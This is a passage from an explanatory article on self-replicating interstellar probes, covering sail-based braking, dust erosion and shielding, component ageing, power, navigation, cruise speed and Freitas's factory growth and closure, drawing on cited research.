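The method does not scale down to very small craft. Drag depends on the loop's area, while the mass of the wire depends on the loop's circumference, so a small loop brakes poorly for its weight. At 0.1c, Gros's wire weighs about 76 grams per metre, so a craft of a few grams could carry only a few centimetres of it. Bailer-Jones judges that magnetic and electric sails would weigh tonnes even if made of light materials that do not yet exist, and would suit only already massive craft, such as nuclear rockets.

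The calculations also depend on the density of the gas. Gros assumes 0.1 protons per cubic centimetre for the trip to Proxima, which lies within a group of gas clouds extending about 15 light-years from the Sun. Beyond these clouds, the voids of the "local bubble" have about a twentieth of that density. There the same loop would need twenty times the distance to stop, over 7 light-years instead of 0.37.

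Earlier estimates were more hopeful. Andrews and Zubrin (1990) studied magnetic sails for both acceleration and braking in *Magnetic Sails And Interstellar Travel*. *Interstellar Travel IV* (Williams, 2026) describes their original design as a loop 50 to 100 km in radius with a mass of about 100 tonnes. Andrews and Zubrin calculated that the field of one loop moving at 750 km/s would reflect protons across an area 75 times the loop's own. Gros gets 18 times for the same loop and could not find the source of the difference.

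In a 1991 paper, Zubrin and Andrews also expected a loop carrying 159,000 amperes to brake a craft effectively from 0.1c. That current is barely above Gros's minimum, at which the loop reflects almost no protons. Zubrin and Andrews treated the gas as a fluid that piles up in a shock wave ahead of the craft, as the solar wind does ahead of the Earth. Gros instead followed protons one at a time, and he leaves open whether such a shock would form. But the field would have to deflect the protons before a shock could form, so running the loop right at the minimum current seems unsafe.

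In Gros's design, the star's own wind or light removes the last 100 km/s of the craft's speed. Near the Earth, the solar wind has five to ten protons per cubic centimetre and blows at around 400 km/s, according to Kezerashvili, so it pushes much harder on a slow craft than interstellar gas does. However, the superconducting loop has to stay cold, which limits how close it can get to the star. A loop that works at 30 K could come within 2.8 times the Earth-Sun distance of Trappist-1, which is very dim. For a star as bright as the Sun, Gros's formula gives a minimum distance of about 120 times the Earth-Sun distance.

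### Electric sails

An electric sail repels protons with long, thin wires held at a high positive voltage. It works best at one speed, because slower protons carry little momentum and faster ones are barely deflected. Raising the voltage raises that speed, but a proton meeting the sail at 0.05c has enough energy to overcome a potential of 1.2 million volts.

The wires also attract electrons, which would soon cancel their charge, so the craft needs an electron gun to expel the electrons. The power the gun needs rises faster than the voltage, and the power supply adds mass.

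Perakis and Hein (2016), in *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration*, propose braking first with a magnetic sail, dropping it once its drag weakens, and finishing with an electric sail. They calculate that an 8,250 kg craft would take 29 years to slow from 0.05c this way, compared with 35 years using only an electric sail and 40 using only a magnetic one. Their formula for magnetic drag has no minimum current, so if Gros is right, the 29-year and 40-year figures are probably too low.

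### Braking with starlight and gravity

Light from the target star can stop a sail if the star is bright enough and the sail's mass is low enough. *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri* (Heller and Hippke, 2017) sets out a route through the three stars of Alpha Centauri. The sail first approaches Alpha Centauri A with its mirror facing the star, and the light pushes it back harder than gravity pulls it in. At its closest, five times the star's radius from the centre, it turns edge-on so that the light cannot speed it up again. The star's gravity then slows it a little more as it moves away. Light and gravity together bend its path towards Alpha Centauri B, where it brakes again before going on to Proxima.

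If gravity is left out, the most speed that one star's light can remove is

v = √(L / (πcrσ))

where L is the star's luminosity, r the closest distance and σ the sail's mass per square metre. To arrive twice as fast, the sail must be four times lighter for its area.

Heller and Hippke assumed a sail of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. It would be 316 metres on a side and weigh 86 grams in all, or 0.00086 grams per square metre. At its maximum arrival speed of 13,800 km/s (0.046c), it would take 95 years to reach Alpha Centauri A and B and another 46 to reach Proxima. Its deceleration would peak at about 1,600 times Earth's gravity.

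Later the same year, Heller, Hippke and Kervella (2017), in *Optimized trajectories to the nearest stars using lightweight high-velocity photon sails*, found a better path. If the sail passes in front of the star instead of swinging behind it, the star's light helps bend its path in the right direction. This raises the maximum speed to 17,050 km/s (0.057c) and cuts the first leg to 75 years. Schoutetens (2019), in *Photon-Sail Trajectory Optimization in Alpha Centauri using Evolutionary Neurocontrol*, used a different optimisation method and a simpler goal, an orbit around one of the two bright stars, and found a maximum speed of 0.055c.

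The fastest route works only when Alpha Centauri A and B line up suitably, which happens about every 80 years. Centauri Dreams' *Braking at Centauri* (2023) reported a plan by Heller to launch in 2035 and arrive in 2092. A reader pointed out that this left only 57 years for a 75-year flight. Heller agreed and calculated that the sail would have had to launch in 2017 to arrive in 2092.

The sail itself is a more serious problem. The bare graphene accounts for 76 of the 86 grams. Heller and colleagues allot 9 grams to the reflective coating and the skeleton, and one gram to the payload. Spread over 100,000 square metres, 9 grams makes a layer thinner than a single atom, yet the sail is supposed to reflect 99.99% of the light. Per square metre, the patterned silicon nitride sheet that Norte's group helped to make is hundreds of times heavier, and by Bailer-Jones's figures the solar sails that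 have flown in Earth orbit were at least 170,000 times heavier. The speed of 0.057c is therefore best treated as that of an ideal mirror with almost no mass.

For a sail closer to Starshot's, weighing one gram and measuring 10 square metres, the speed it can shed at Alpha Centauri A drops to about 1,200 km/s, or 0.004c, so the flight would take over a thousand years. Schoutetens finds that a Starshot-type sail would take over 2,000 years to reach an orbit there.

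The target star matters nearly as much as the sail. Sirius A is about twice as far away as Alpha Centauri but about 25 times as luminous as the Sun. Heller and colleagues calculate that a graphene sail could reach it and stop in 69 years if a laser first accelerated the sail to 0.125c. Proxima is so dim that the same sail could stop there only if it arrived at about 1,280 km/s or less, unless it first slowed down at Alpha Centauri A and B. For magnetic sails, a dim star is better because it is less likely to overheat the superconductor.

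A sail that picks up electric charge on the way would also interact with the star's magnetic field. *Photogravimagnetic assists of light sails* (Forgan, Heller and Hippke, 2017) finds that this begins to matter for a 10-square-metre sail at around 10 microcoulombs per gram. Depending on the sign of the charge, the field can add to the braking or send the sail looping around the field lines and out of the system in an essentially random direction. The sail would have to measure its charge and correct its course without help from Earth.

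### Forward's staged sail

In 1984 Robert Forward, a physicist at Hughes Research Laboratories, proposed braking a sail with the laser that launched it. A beam from home can only push a sail away, so Forward added a second mirror to send the light back. LunarSail's *Using Laser-Pushed Lightsails For Interstellar Travel* describes a 71-tonne payload sail 30 km across, surrounded by a ring-shaped sail 100 km across and roughly ten times as heavy.

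A 7.2-terawatt laser accelerates the payload sail and the ring together to 0.21c. Near Alpha Centauri, the payload sail detaches and turns its mirror towards the ring ahead of it. A 26-terawatt beam from home then strikes the ring, which reflects the light back onto the front of the payload sail. The light slows the payload to a halt and pushes the ring past the star. Centauri Dreams' *laser technologies for starflight* (2013) describes a larger version for the star Epsilon Eridani, in which the sail separates 0.4 light-years before arrival and later divides again to bring a crew home.

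Of all these methods, Forward's allows the fastest cruise but requires the most from the sender. The braking beam alone takes more power than humanity now uses. Forward assumed a lens 1,000 km wide in the outer solar system to focus it. At a wavelength of one micrometre, this lens would produce a spot about 100 km wide at Alpha Centauri, so the beam would only just fit on the ring. The operators would also have to fire the beam over four years in advance, aiming at where they expected the ring to be when the light arrived.

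Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Arrival* (2014) objects that such a craft depends on decisions made far away. If the home system turned off the laser in the decades after launch, a replicating probe would fly past its target and leave no descendants. The article also describes an alternative that Forward and Philip Norem considered. An electrically charged probe would overshoot the star, let the galaxy's magnetic field turn it around, and approach from the far side, where a beam from home could brake it directly. Forward doubted that anyone knew the strength of that field well enough.

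### What braking does to the choice of speed

The table gives the cruising speed from which each published design, or a calculation based on one, could stop.

| Method | Cruising speed | Craft mass | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion rocket | 0.123c | nearly 800,000 t at launch | single fuel pellets ignited in a laboratory |
| Magnetic sail, fast | 0.1c | 400 to 1,500 t | superconducting tape, no complete sail |
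| Magnetic sail, slow | 0.0033c | 1.5 t | superconducting tape, no complete sail |
| Magnetic and electric sails | 0.05c | 8.25 t | calculations |
| Starlight, graphene sail | 0.046c to 0.057c | 86 g | far heavier solar sails in space |
| Starlight, Starshot-like sail | 0.004c | 1 g | sail samples of a few centimetres |
| Staged laser sail | 0.21c | over 700 t | small laser arrays and sail samples |

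Braking is a serious problem for the gram-scale laser sail, which otherwise seems the closest to a workable fast craft. Starshot's sail would arrive at 0.2c, about 50 times too fast for Alpha Centauri A to stop it, and it is far too light to carry a magnetic sail. Designers of such craft have mostly accepted this limit. Universe Today's *Laser-Swarm Science at the Proxima Centauri System*, a 2026 proposal, describes a swarm of tiny probes that would still make a fast flyby.

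A probe that has to stop without a fusion engine or an atom-thin mirror would probably cruise at well under 1% of the speed of light. A laser of Starshot's class could launch a tonne of equipment at only roughly that speed anyway, so the need to stop reduces cruise speed less than it seems to.

A braking laser at the destination would remove most of these difficulties because it could stop an incoming sail, but it would have to be built first. As a reader of Centauri Dreams remarked, beams at both ends suit transport between settled systems rather than exploration. The first self-replicating probe to reach each new star would have no laser there to stop it, so it must carry its own brake or use what the star provides.

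## Surviving the crossing

Space near the Sun contains about one gas particle per cubic centimetre, mostly hydrogen. Dust grains are a trillion times rarer, but they are so much heavier that the dust has about a hundredth of the gas's mass. These are round figures from Bailer-Jones. The gas is thinner towards Alpha Centauri, where *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) uses measurements that put the average at 0.07 to 0.24 atoms per cubic centimetre.

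The interstellar medium is close to a perfect vacuum for a probe moving at Voyager's speed, but a probe at 0.1c hits the gas and dust in its path at 30,000 km/s, and they strike its front as a beam of radiation.

### What atoms and dust grains do to a surface

Each hydrogen atom strikes the probe with 4.7 million electronvolts of energy at 0.1c and 19 million at 0.2c, similar to the energies of protons in the hospital cyclotrons that make medical isotopes. The atom loses its electron at once, and the bare nucleus travels into the material, typically stopping within a few millimetres.

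Hydrogen and helium mainly warm the surface. In gas with 0.1 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, they deliver about 3 watts per square metre at 0.1c and 25 watts at 0.2c. Hoang and colleagues' formula gives a surface temperature of about 145 K at the higher speed. *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (Long, 2023) gives 135 K for a Starshot probe. A very large craft collects more heat in total. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) finds that such a craft could coast with almost no loss of speed while its hull absorbed tens of megawatts.

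Heavier atoms such as iron do lasting damage. They lose energy so quickly that they melt a cylinder of material a few nanometres in radius along their path, and it solidifies before its atoms can return to their old arrangement, leaving a track. Tracks form in quartz when the incoming atom loses more than 1,500 electronvolts per nanometre. The threshold for graphite is 5,100, because graphite carries the heat away faster. Faster incoming atoms lose less energy per nanometre, so this damage decreases with speed, and above 0.2c graphite shows no tracks. Over the trip to Alpha Centauri, gas would weaken quartz to a depth of about 0.1 mm and graphite to about 0.01 mm.

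Dust is far more destructive, because billions of heavy atoms arrive at the same spot together. A grain one micrometre across, with a density of 3 grams per cubic centimetre, has a mass of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg. Its impact energy is

½mv² ≈ 0.7 joules at 0.1c, and 2.9 joules at 0.2c

The lower figure is about the energy of a small apple falling off a table. If half of that energy heats graphite, it can vaporise roughly 0.003 cubic millimetres, about six million times the grain's volume.

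### How thick a shield has to be

Hoang and colleagues calculated the total damage for speeds from 0.05c to 0.5c. For gas, they took the energy losses of the 16 most common elements from standard ion-beam software and the track widths from laboratory experiments. For dust, they treated each grain as a cluster of atoms and assumed that half its energy heats the target. They added up the craters for a standard mix of interstellar grains with radii up to one micrometre.

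At 0.2c, dust vaporises the front of the craft to a depth of about 0.5 mm if the amount of gas and dust towards Alpha Centauri is at the low end of the measured range, and up to three times as deep at the high end. Even at the low end, graphite melts to a depth of 1 mm and quartz to 3 mm. Hoang and colleagues recommend a graphite shield 1 to 3 mm thick. Bailer-Jones cites the same simulations in support of a graphite or quartz shield about a centimetre thick, and expects much of it to erode on the way. The extra thickness seems sensible for quartz, which melts to a depth of a centimetre in some of the calculations.

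Bailer-Jones notes that no experiment has reproduced these dust impacts, even at 0.05c to 0.1c. Laboratory data support the results for gas, but the results for dust depend on an assumed share of energy and on a model that counts only material hot enough to melt or vaporise. If the shock also cracks the shield or throws off solid pieces, as impacts in Earth orbit do at much lower speeds, the real craters would be bigger.

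Other estimates for a mission to Proxima at 0.2c are still rough. Long expects a Starshot probe to lose between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁸ grams a second. Over a 21-year flight, that adds up to between 7 milligrams and 7 grams, and the upper figure exceeds the craft's mass. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, calculates that dust would deliver about 5,600 joules to a craft only a centimetre wide. An aluminium shield a centimetre thick would add 2 grams, and a realistic shield plus radiation-hardened electronics would add tens of grams.

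A craft of a few grams cannot carry that much protection, so its designers try to reduce the area that dust can hit. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes disc-shaped probes 4 metres wide that fly edge-on. With a rim 20 mm high, each disc meets about 160 times less dust than it would face-on. The leading edge is a thin sheet of diamond backed by 20 mm of aerogel, an extremely light solid foam.

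Shielding takes up a smaller share of a larger probe's mass, because frontal area grows more slowly than mass. A centimetre of graphite weighs 22.5 kg per square metre, about 2% of the mass of a one-tonne probe with a front of one square metre. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) cites a 2018 study of message-carrying probes, which similarly found that a shield adds little mass to a well-designed probe travelling below about 0.2c. Hoang and colleagues also mention flying a thin foil some distance ahead of the craft to break each grain into a spray of ions before impact. They calculate that an electric charge would not repel the grains, because the grains carry far too much energy.

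### The chance of meeting a large grain

A shield stops grains only up to a certain size. On a journey of length d, a craft with frontal area A sweeps out a volume Ad. If each unit of volume contains on average n grains large enough to destroy the craft, the expected number of fatal hits is nAd. For grains scattered at random, the chance of meeting none is

p = exp(−nAd)

The value of n depends on the craft as well as the dust. Hoang and colleagues find that a one-gram needle, 5 cm long and 3 mm wide, would not survive hitting a grain 15 micrometres in radius at 0.2c. Their standard dust model contains practically no grains that large, so it puts the chance of hitting one at about 10⁻⁵⁰. But that model describes the galaxy's average dust, and spacecraft and radar have detected larger interstellar grains in the solar system.

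From those detections, the same paper estimates a chance of 8 in 100 million of hitting a grain larger than 10 micrometres in a 20-year flight. This looks much too low, because the detected grains drift through the solar system at tens of kilometres per second. The probe moves over a thousand times faster, so it meets them over a thousand times as often. With that correction, the paper's formula for the flow of grains gives roughly 1%. Another model in the paper, based on dust in the outer solar system, also gives about 1% for grains larger than 5 micrometres, though Hoang and colleagues expect fewer such grains on the actual route. Losing one needle in a hundred would be easy to accept.

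Nobody knows n for a heavy, shielded probe, but an invented value shows how the formula works. Suppose the probe has a frontal area of one square metre and there is one lethal grain in every 40 million cubic kilometres. For the trip to Proxima, nAd is then about 1, and the probe has a 37% chance of arriving. If the senders launch ten, the chance that all fail is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. With a quarter of the frontal area, each probe has a 78% chance of arriving, and the senders need to launch only three to reduce the chance that all fail to about 1%.

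Eubanks and colleagues would launch 1,000 probes and assume that 300 remain to send data home after losses from all causes, including the deliberate sacrifice of some probes.

This calculation assumes that the probes fail independently. Ten identical probes with a joint that fails after 300 years will all fail on a 400-year flight, so sending more of them protects much less against ageing than against dust.

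### Ageing without a repair shop

In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) makes the most detailed case that ageing could stop such a probe. Most of the article is about manufacturing at the destination, but its last objection is that the probe must first arrive in working order, after a voyage that Marinko assumes would last tens of thousands of years.

Cosmic rays can damage a probe's chips by leaving electric charge trapped in their insulating layers, which gradually shifts the voltages at which the transistors switch. Single particles can also flip bits in memory, although error-correcting codes can repair many of these errors. Turyshev estimates a dose of 1,000 to 10,000 rad behind a few millimetres of aluminium on a fast mission. If that mission lasts 21 years, the same rate gives 40,000 to 400,000 rad over 900 years, and 3.5 to 35 million rad over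 the 75,000 years Voyager would take to travel as far as Proxima. Chips hardened for space typically tolerate between 100,000 and a million rad. A crossing of several centuries is therefore near the limit of existing hardware, and one of 75,000 years is well beyond it without much thicker shielding.

Radiation also knocks atoms out of place in metals, which makes them brittle. Other changes happen without radiation. Atoms diffuse across solder joints and thin films, which weakens the joints. Parts under load slowly stretch. Tin and zinc coatings grow fine metal whiskers that can short-circuit neighbouring contacts, and clean metal surfaces that touch in a vacuum can weld together. Marinko argues that solder joints and thin films are never in their most stable state. They last because their atoms move slowly, but on a long enough flight even slow movement is enough to ruin them.

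Engineers have little experience to draw on. Voyager 1 has run for nearly 50 years, with spare systems in use and many instruments off, and Bailer-Jones expects it to stop working within a few years. One reader who replied to Marinko said that hobbyists restoring computers only 20 to 30 years old find leaking capacitors, plastic that shatters, and memory chips that have lost their contents. The same reader added that machines from the 1970s and 1980s often last better than later ones. Another said that older chips, with their coarser wiring, also stand up better to particle damage in space. A designer could choose such chips, but the computer would be heavier and slower.

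The best way to limit diffusion is probably to switch the probe off and let it get cold. The diffusion rate is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy an atom needs to jump to a new position, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For a jump that needs half an electronvolt, a plausible value for solder, cooling from 300 K to 200 K slows diffusion about 16,000 times. At 100 K it practically stops. Marinko's list of ageing mechanisms leaves out the effect of cooling, which considerably weakens the argument for every mechanism that depends on moving atoms.

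Cold does not stop cosmic rays, and it makes some of their damage worse. Many of the atoms they displace in a metal return to their positions if the metal is warm, but in a very cold metal they stay displaced and defects accumulate. Ordinary tin also becomes crumbly in the cold, so designers would have to choose alloys that do not. If its heater still worked, a probe might stay cold for most of the flight and warm itself occasionally to repair the radiation damage.

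A third reader suggested embedding the probe in ice to protect it from radiation. This would work, but the ice would have to be several metres thick. A layer five metres thick around a probe two metres across would weigh about 830 tonnes, and the ship would have to accelerate and stop all of it. Ice therefore suits a fast probe much less well than a very slow one, perhaps one that travels inside a comet.

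Spare parts can make up for moderate wear. If a part lasts a century in use, and unused copies do not age, a 900-year crossing needs nine copies. A 75,000-year crossing needs 750, and the assumption that spares do not age is much harder to defend over that time.

A replicating probe already carries manufacturing equipment, so it could also recycle worn parts into new ones during the flight. This would take power, and the probe could not replace parts it is unable to make. Marinko objects to all such schemes because "the repair systems age too". They do, but if two repair machines can each rebuild the other, the pair can last longer than either would alone. Nobody has built such a pair, so for now self-repair is possible only in principle.

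### Power between the stars

Starlight is almost useless as a power source in mid-flight. The radiation density that Hoang and colleagues use is equivalent to about 26 microwatts per square metre, roughly 50 million times less than sunlight at the Earth, so the probe has to carry its own energy.

Eubanks and colleagues would power their tiny probes with strontium-90. Its radioactive decay releases electrons, whose energy a semiconductor converts directly into electricity. The team expects a power system weighing a third of a gram to produce 9 milliwatts at launch and 6 at Proxima. Bailer-Jones writes that existing devices of this type weigh many grams and produce less than one milliwatt, so the design needs at least a hundredfold improvement in power per gram.

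Radioisotope power sources would run down on a slow crossing. Strontium-90 loses half its activity every 29 years, and plutonium-238, which powers Voyager, every 88. After 900 years, less than a thousandth of the plutonium would be left. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a fission reactor that stayed off during the flight would arrive with its fuel almost intact. But the reactor would have to start reliably after centuries of disuse, and only a fairly heavy probe could carry one, because fission needs a critical mass.

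The gas is another source of energy at high speed. Hoang and colleagues suggest drawing power from the temperature difference between the probe's hot front and cold rear. The gas delivers only about 3 watts per square metre at 0.1c, and a thousandth of that at 0.01c, so this method could power a clock on a fast probe but hardly any repair equipment.

### Finding the way

A course error of one arcsecond at departure grows to almost 200 million kilometres by Proxima, more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. For a probe travelling at 0.1c, correcting the error early in the flight takes only about 145 m/s of delta-v. But the probe has to detect the error first, and signals from Earth would soon be years out of date when they arrived.

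A probe can work out its position and velocity by measuring the angles between pairs of stars and comparing them with an accurate star catalogue. As it travels, nearby stars shift against distant ones, and Sirius would move 27 degrees across the sky during a trip to Proxima. The probe's speed also makes stars appear to crowd towards the direction of travel, by up to about 6 degrees at 0.1c.

Eubanks and colleagues estimate that a few hundred measurements would fix a probe's position to within about 10 million kilometres. That is accurate enough to find a planetary system, but not for the starlight braking that Heller and Hippke propose, in which the probe passes about 4 million kilometres from the centre of Alpha Centauri A. The probe would have to refine its position on the way in, using the target star itself. Velocity is harder to measure from star positions. Measurements over a few weeks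 would leave an error of about 100 km/s, which measuring the Doppler shift in the stars' light could reduce to about 1 km/s.

Pulsars, spinning neutron stars that emit regular pulses, allow more precise navigation near the Solar System. A probe compares the arrival time of each pulse with the time expected at the Sun, and three pulsars give its position in three dimensions. Chinese experiments in Earth orbit reached a precision of a few tens of kilometres, according to Bailer-Jones.

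That precision would not hold on a journey of several light-years. Eubanks and colleagues point out that astronomers do not know the distances of pulsars to better than many light-years. Once the probe has moved far enough to see a pulsar from a different angle, this uncertainty can make the predicted pulse times wrong by hundreds of seconds, equivalent to a position error of roughly 100 million kilometres. The first probe would therefore navigate better by stars, and its observations could measure the pulsar distances more precisely for later probes.

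### Choosing a speed

In *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), a follow-up to the first article, Marinko describes a choice between two missions. A slow probe built with today's technology would have to survive 50,000 years of ageing, while a fast one would have to survive travelling through the interstellar medium at 0.1c. Marinko plans to compare the two in detail as part of a paper design for a replicating probe.

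The table compares these extremes and a speed between them for a trip to Proxima. The erosion depths at 0.2c come from Hoang and colleagues. Those at lower speeds are calculated by assuming that erosion is proportional to the square of the speed, as in their formula.

| Speed | Flight time | Energy of a one-micrometre grain | Depth that dust erodes | Flight time compared with Voyager's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
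| 0.2c | 21 years | 2.9 J | 0.5 to 1.5 mm | under half |
| 0.1c | 42 years | 0.7 J | 0.1 to 0.4 mm | about the same |
| 0.01c | 425 years | 0.007 J | 1 to 4 micrometres | 9 times |
| 17 km/s | 75,000 years | 0.0000002 J | negligible | 1,500 times |

Slowing down also reduces the risk from large grains. At speed v, the smallest lethal grain has a mass proportional to 1/v². In the measurements that Hoang and colleagues quote, the number of grains above a mass m is roughly proportional to m^-1.1, so the density of lethal grains is proportional to about v^2.2. A probe that slows from 0.1c to 0.01c faces about 160 times fewer of them, and in the invented example its chance of arriving rises from 37% to over 99%.

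Most of the protection from dust therefore comes from the first tenfold cut in speed. Slowing down further adds very little protection and tens of thousands of years of ageing, so both of Marinko's options look worse than a crossing of a few centuries. The need to brake also suggested a similar speed, at or somewhat below 0.01c, for a probe without a fusion engine. The probe would still have to last about ten times longer than any spacecraft has yet run, which is difficult, but much less so than lasting fifty millennia.

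A replicating probe needs that kind of endurance anyway if its factory is as slow as Freitas's, though after landing it can use fresh material to replace what wears out.

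## Building a copy from local material

Once it has stopped, Freitas's probe has to use 443 tonnes of landed equipment to build a new ship of 10.7 million tonnes. Most of that is fuel, but 560,000 tonnes is engines, tanks, structure and electronics. On Earth, thousands of companies share this kind of work, and each buys what it cannot make. The probe has no suppliers, so it has to do everything at a single site, from prospecting to testing.

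### From rock to finished ship

Designers disagree about where to land. Freitas chose a moon about 100 km across that orbits a gas giant, because the giant's atmosphere contains the fuel. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, chose asteroids for a much smaller craft, because landing on a large body and leaving it takes a lot of propellant. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, prefers a large moon like ours, because the useful minerals are scattered over many asteroids in different orbits and loose material is hard to handle in almost no gravity. But Ellery quotes an estimate that only about one rocky planet in twelve has such a moon.

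Freitas's mining robots would dig up 3.9 tonnes of rock a second for 500 years, leaving a pit 20 metres deep and 20 km in radius. He based their size on shovels and bulldozers on Earth. This may well be optimistic for a moon with less than 1% of Earth's gravity, because a digging machine uses its weight to push against the ground, though Freitas thought it might be pessimistic. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) suggests a drill modelled on the egg-laying organ of the wood wasp. Its two halves take turns gripping the hole and digging, so it needs little weight, but something still has to hold it down at the start.

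The ship needs so much rock because it contains scarce metals. Molybdenum makes up only 1.6 parts per million of the moon, and the ship needs 64,000 tonnes of it, which accounts for two-thirds of the digging. Aluminium, the metal the ship uses most, accounts for about 2 of the 3,860 kg dug each second. Freitas added up the rock for each element separately. If the refineries took every element from the same rock, they would need only the 2,540 kg a second required for molybdenum, which is still about 70,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of ship. He estimated that a design better matched to the local rock could cut the ship's mass or its replication time by a factor of ten or more.

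Ellery's scheme refines metals with a small set of reactions that recycle their ingredients. Carbon monoxide flows over metal from an iron-rich asteroid and combines with nickel at 55°C to form a gas. Iron does the same at 175°C and about a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Reversing the reaction leaves pure metal and releases the carbon monoxide for reuse. Industry on Earth already purifies nickel this way. To extract aluminium from rock, the factory would first use acid to isolate aluminium oxide. An electric current in molten calcium chloride, at 900 to 1,000°C, would then remove the oxygen and leave a metal powder for a 3D printer. The factory would have to recover its acid each time because chlorine is scarce in asteroids.

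Freitas allots only 54 tonnes of a 346,000-tonne factory to the robots that make and assemble parts. He started from heavy industry on Earth, where a worker produces about 50 tonnes a year, and replaced each worker with a one-tonne robot. But that worker uses presses, lathes and cranes that weigh far more than a tonne, so the total seems much too low, even with another 59 tonnes of equipment to alloy and shape the metal beforehand. Inspection robots would check the ore and the purity of the refined elements, and look for flaws in the finished parts. Freitas roughly guessed that they would weigh 1% as much as the repair fleet.

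Fuelling takes more equipment than any other step. The ship needs 10.1 million tonnes of deuterium and helium-3, and helium-3 makes up about 27 millionths of the gas giant's atmosphere by mass. Floating factories, held up like hot-air balloons by reactor heat, would process 14.5 tonnes of atmosphere a second. About 21 have to be working at any time, and each lasts about 19 years, so the main factory has to build 560 over five centuries. A hundred tankers carry the fuel to the moon. The floating factories and tankers make up half the main factory's mass. As Ellery points out, a ship that uses no propellant needs neither, though a ship launched by laser would need the laser instead.

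### Growing the factory first

If the seed began work on the ship as soon as it landed, it would take 390,000 years to finish. Freitas therefore has it make more of its own equipment first. Each new machine helps to make others, so the mass grows exponentially:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(gt)

Here M₀ is the seed's mass, 443 tonnes, and g is the growth rate, 1.33% a year. The equipment's mass doubles every 52 years and reaches 346,000 tonnes after 500 years, when the equipment switches to building the ship.

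Freitas assumed a thousand-year generation, with 500 years for each stage. He then estimated how much machinery each job would need to finish on time and found that the total fitted within 346,000 tonnes with 18% to spare. He called fuel the "most demanding material requirement", but it is not the slowest step because he sized the fuel fleet and the refineries for the same deadline.

Several of his inputs are also guesses. He took the refineries' output from a design for an aluminium plant that would use lunar soil, and multiplied it by ten to allow for progress. More than half of the ship's non-fuel mass had no specified material, so he estimated its composition from what American industry consumed in the 1970s.

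His growth formula suggests a better schedule. If the seed grew for about 640 years, the factory would be 6.7 times as large and could build and fuel the ship in 75 years. The first copy would then leave after roughly 720 years.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, assumes much faster growth. It describes a 100-ton seed factory that would land on the Moon and expand using only local resources and established ways of processing them. The designers chose one year as a trial replication time, and their rough estimates of the machinery were consistent with 100 tons. Nobody has built either factory, but much of the difference from the starship probably comes from the materials. The lunar factory would make most of its parts from aluminium, magnesium, iron and cast basalt, all common on the Moon, and would have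 no starship to fuel.

If one factory copied itself once a year, and every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years. If all the existing factories worked together on each new one, the second would take a year, the third half a year, the fourth a third of a year, and so on, giving over 12,000 after ten years. This assumes that transport and coordination take no time or resources and, more importantly, that the factories can make all their own parts.

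### Three kinds of closure

Freitas and Gilbreath define closure as a system's ability to supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique it uses. The NASA study proposed an iterative method for finding and closing gaps. In such a method, the designer lists everything the factory uses, adds a machine for each item it cannot make, and then adds those machines' parts to the list. The list stops growing only if each addition creates fewer new needs than it removes.

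Engineers usually measure closure by mass, but they can also measure it by number of parts, so that a chip counts as much as a steel beam. A machine with ten heavy beams made locally and a thousand light chips brought from home could have 95% closure by mass and 1% by number of parts. Borgue and Hein note that the parts hardest to copy also tend to be light, so closure is usually higher by mass than by number of parts.

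A system has energy closure if its own power plant can supply all the energy needed to make a copy, including the copy's power plant. If making each kilogram of the copy takes e joules, and the system has P watts per kilogram of its own mass, copying takes at least e/P seconds. Ellery assumes 2 megawatts of electricity for a 20-tonne factory module, or 100 watts per kilogram. If the copy took a billion joules per kilogram, about 20 times the energy used to smelt a kilogram of aluminium, copying would take about four months at minimum.

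Replication takes much longer with poor ore. Freitas's refineries would use about 66 billion joules for each kilogram of ship, and if Ellery's module used as much energy per kilogram, it would need 21 years. The 2022 paper's assumption that replication takes a few years at most therefore depends on avoiding rare elements.

### How far a stock of vitamins goes

Suppose a 500-tonne seed has 96% closure by mass. Each copy then needs 4% of 500 tonnes, or 20 tonnes, of vitamins. The number of copies a stock allows is

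copies = stock / (seed mass × (1 − closure))

so 200 tonnes of vitamins are enough for ten copies, whether the original builds them all or shares the stock with its descendants.

| Closure by mass | Vitamins per copy | Copies from 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 20 t | 10 |
| 99% | 5 t | 40 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 t | 400 |
| 100% | none | no limit from vitamins |

At 96% closure, the population stops at eleven seeds, including the original, no matter how fast it doubles. It would reach that number in three and a half years if it doubled every year, and in about 175 years if it doubled every 50.

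Regular deliveries help, but a constant supply can sustain only linear growth. If 20 tonnes of vitamins arrive each year, enough for one new seed, the population eventually grows by one seed a year, however quickly each seed could copy itself. Growth stays exponential only if closure is complete or deliveries grow in proportion to the population. A shorter doubling time leads to a much larger population only in those two cases.

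A slow replicator also uses some of its vitamins for repairs. At the rate of wear Freitas assumed, a 500-tonne seed would need about 220 tonnes of spare parts over 500 years. If 4% of that had to come from home, repairs would use about 9 tonnes of vitamins, nearly half as much as a copy needs.

His own probe could not work at 96% closure. Its seed grows almost 800-fold and then builds a ship, so the factory and ship together contain 906,000 tonnes of parts. The probe would have to bring 4% of that, or 36,000 tonnes, which is about 80 times the mass of the seed. Even if it carried vitamins weighing as much as the seed, it would need 99.95% closure. A design that must first grow a huge factory is therefore very sensitive to small gaps in closure.

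### Bringing the hard parts or simplifying them

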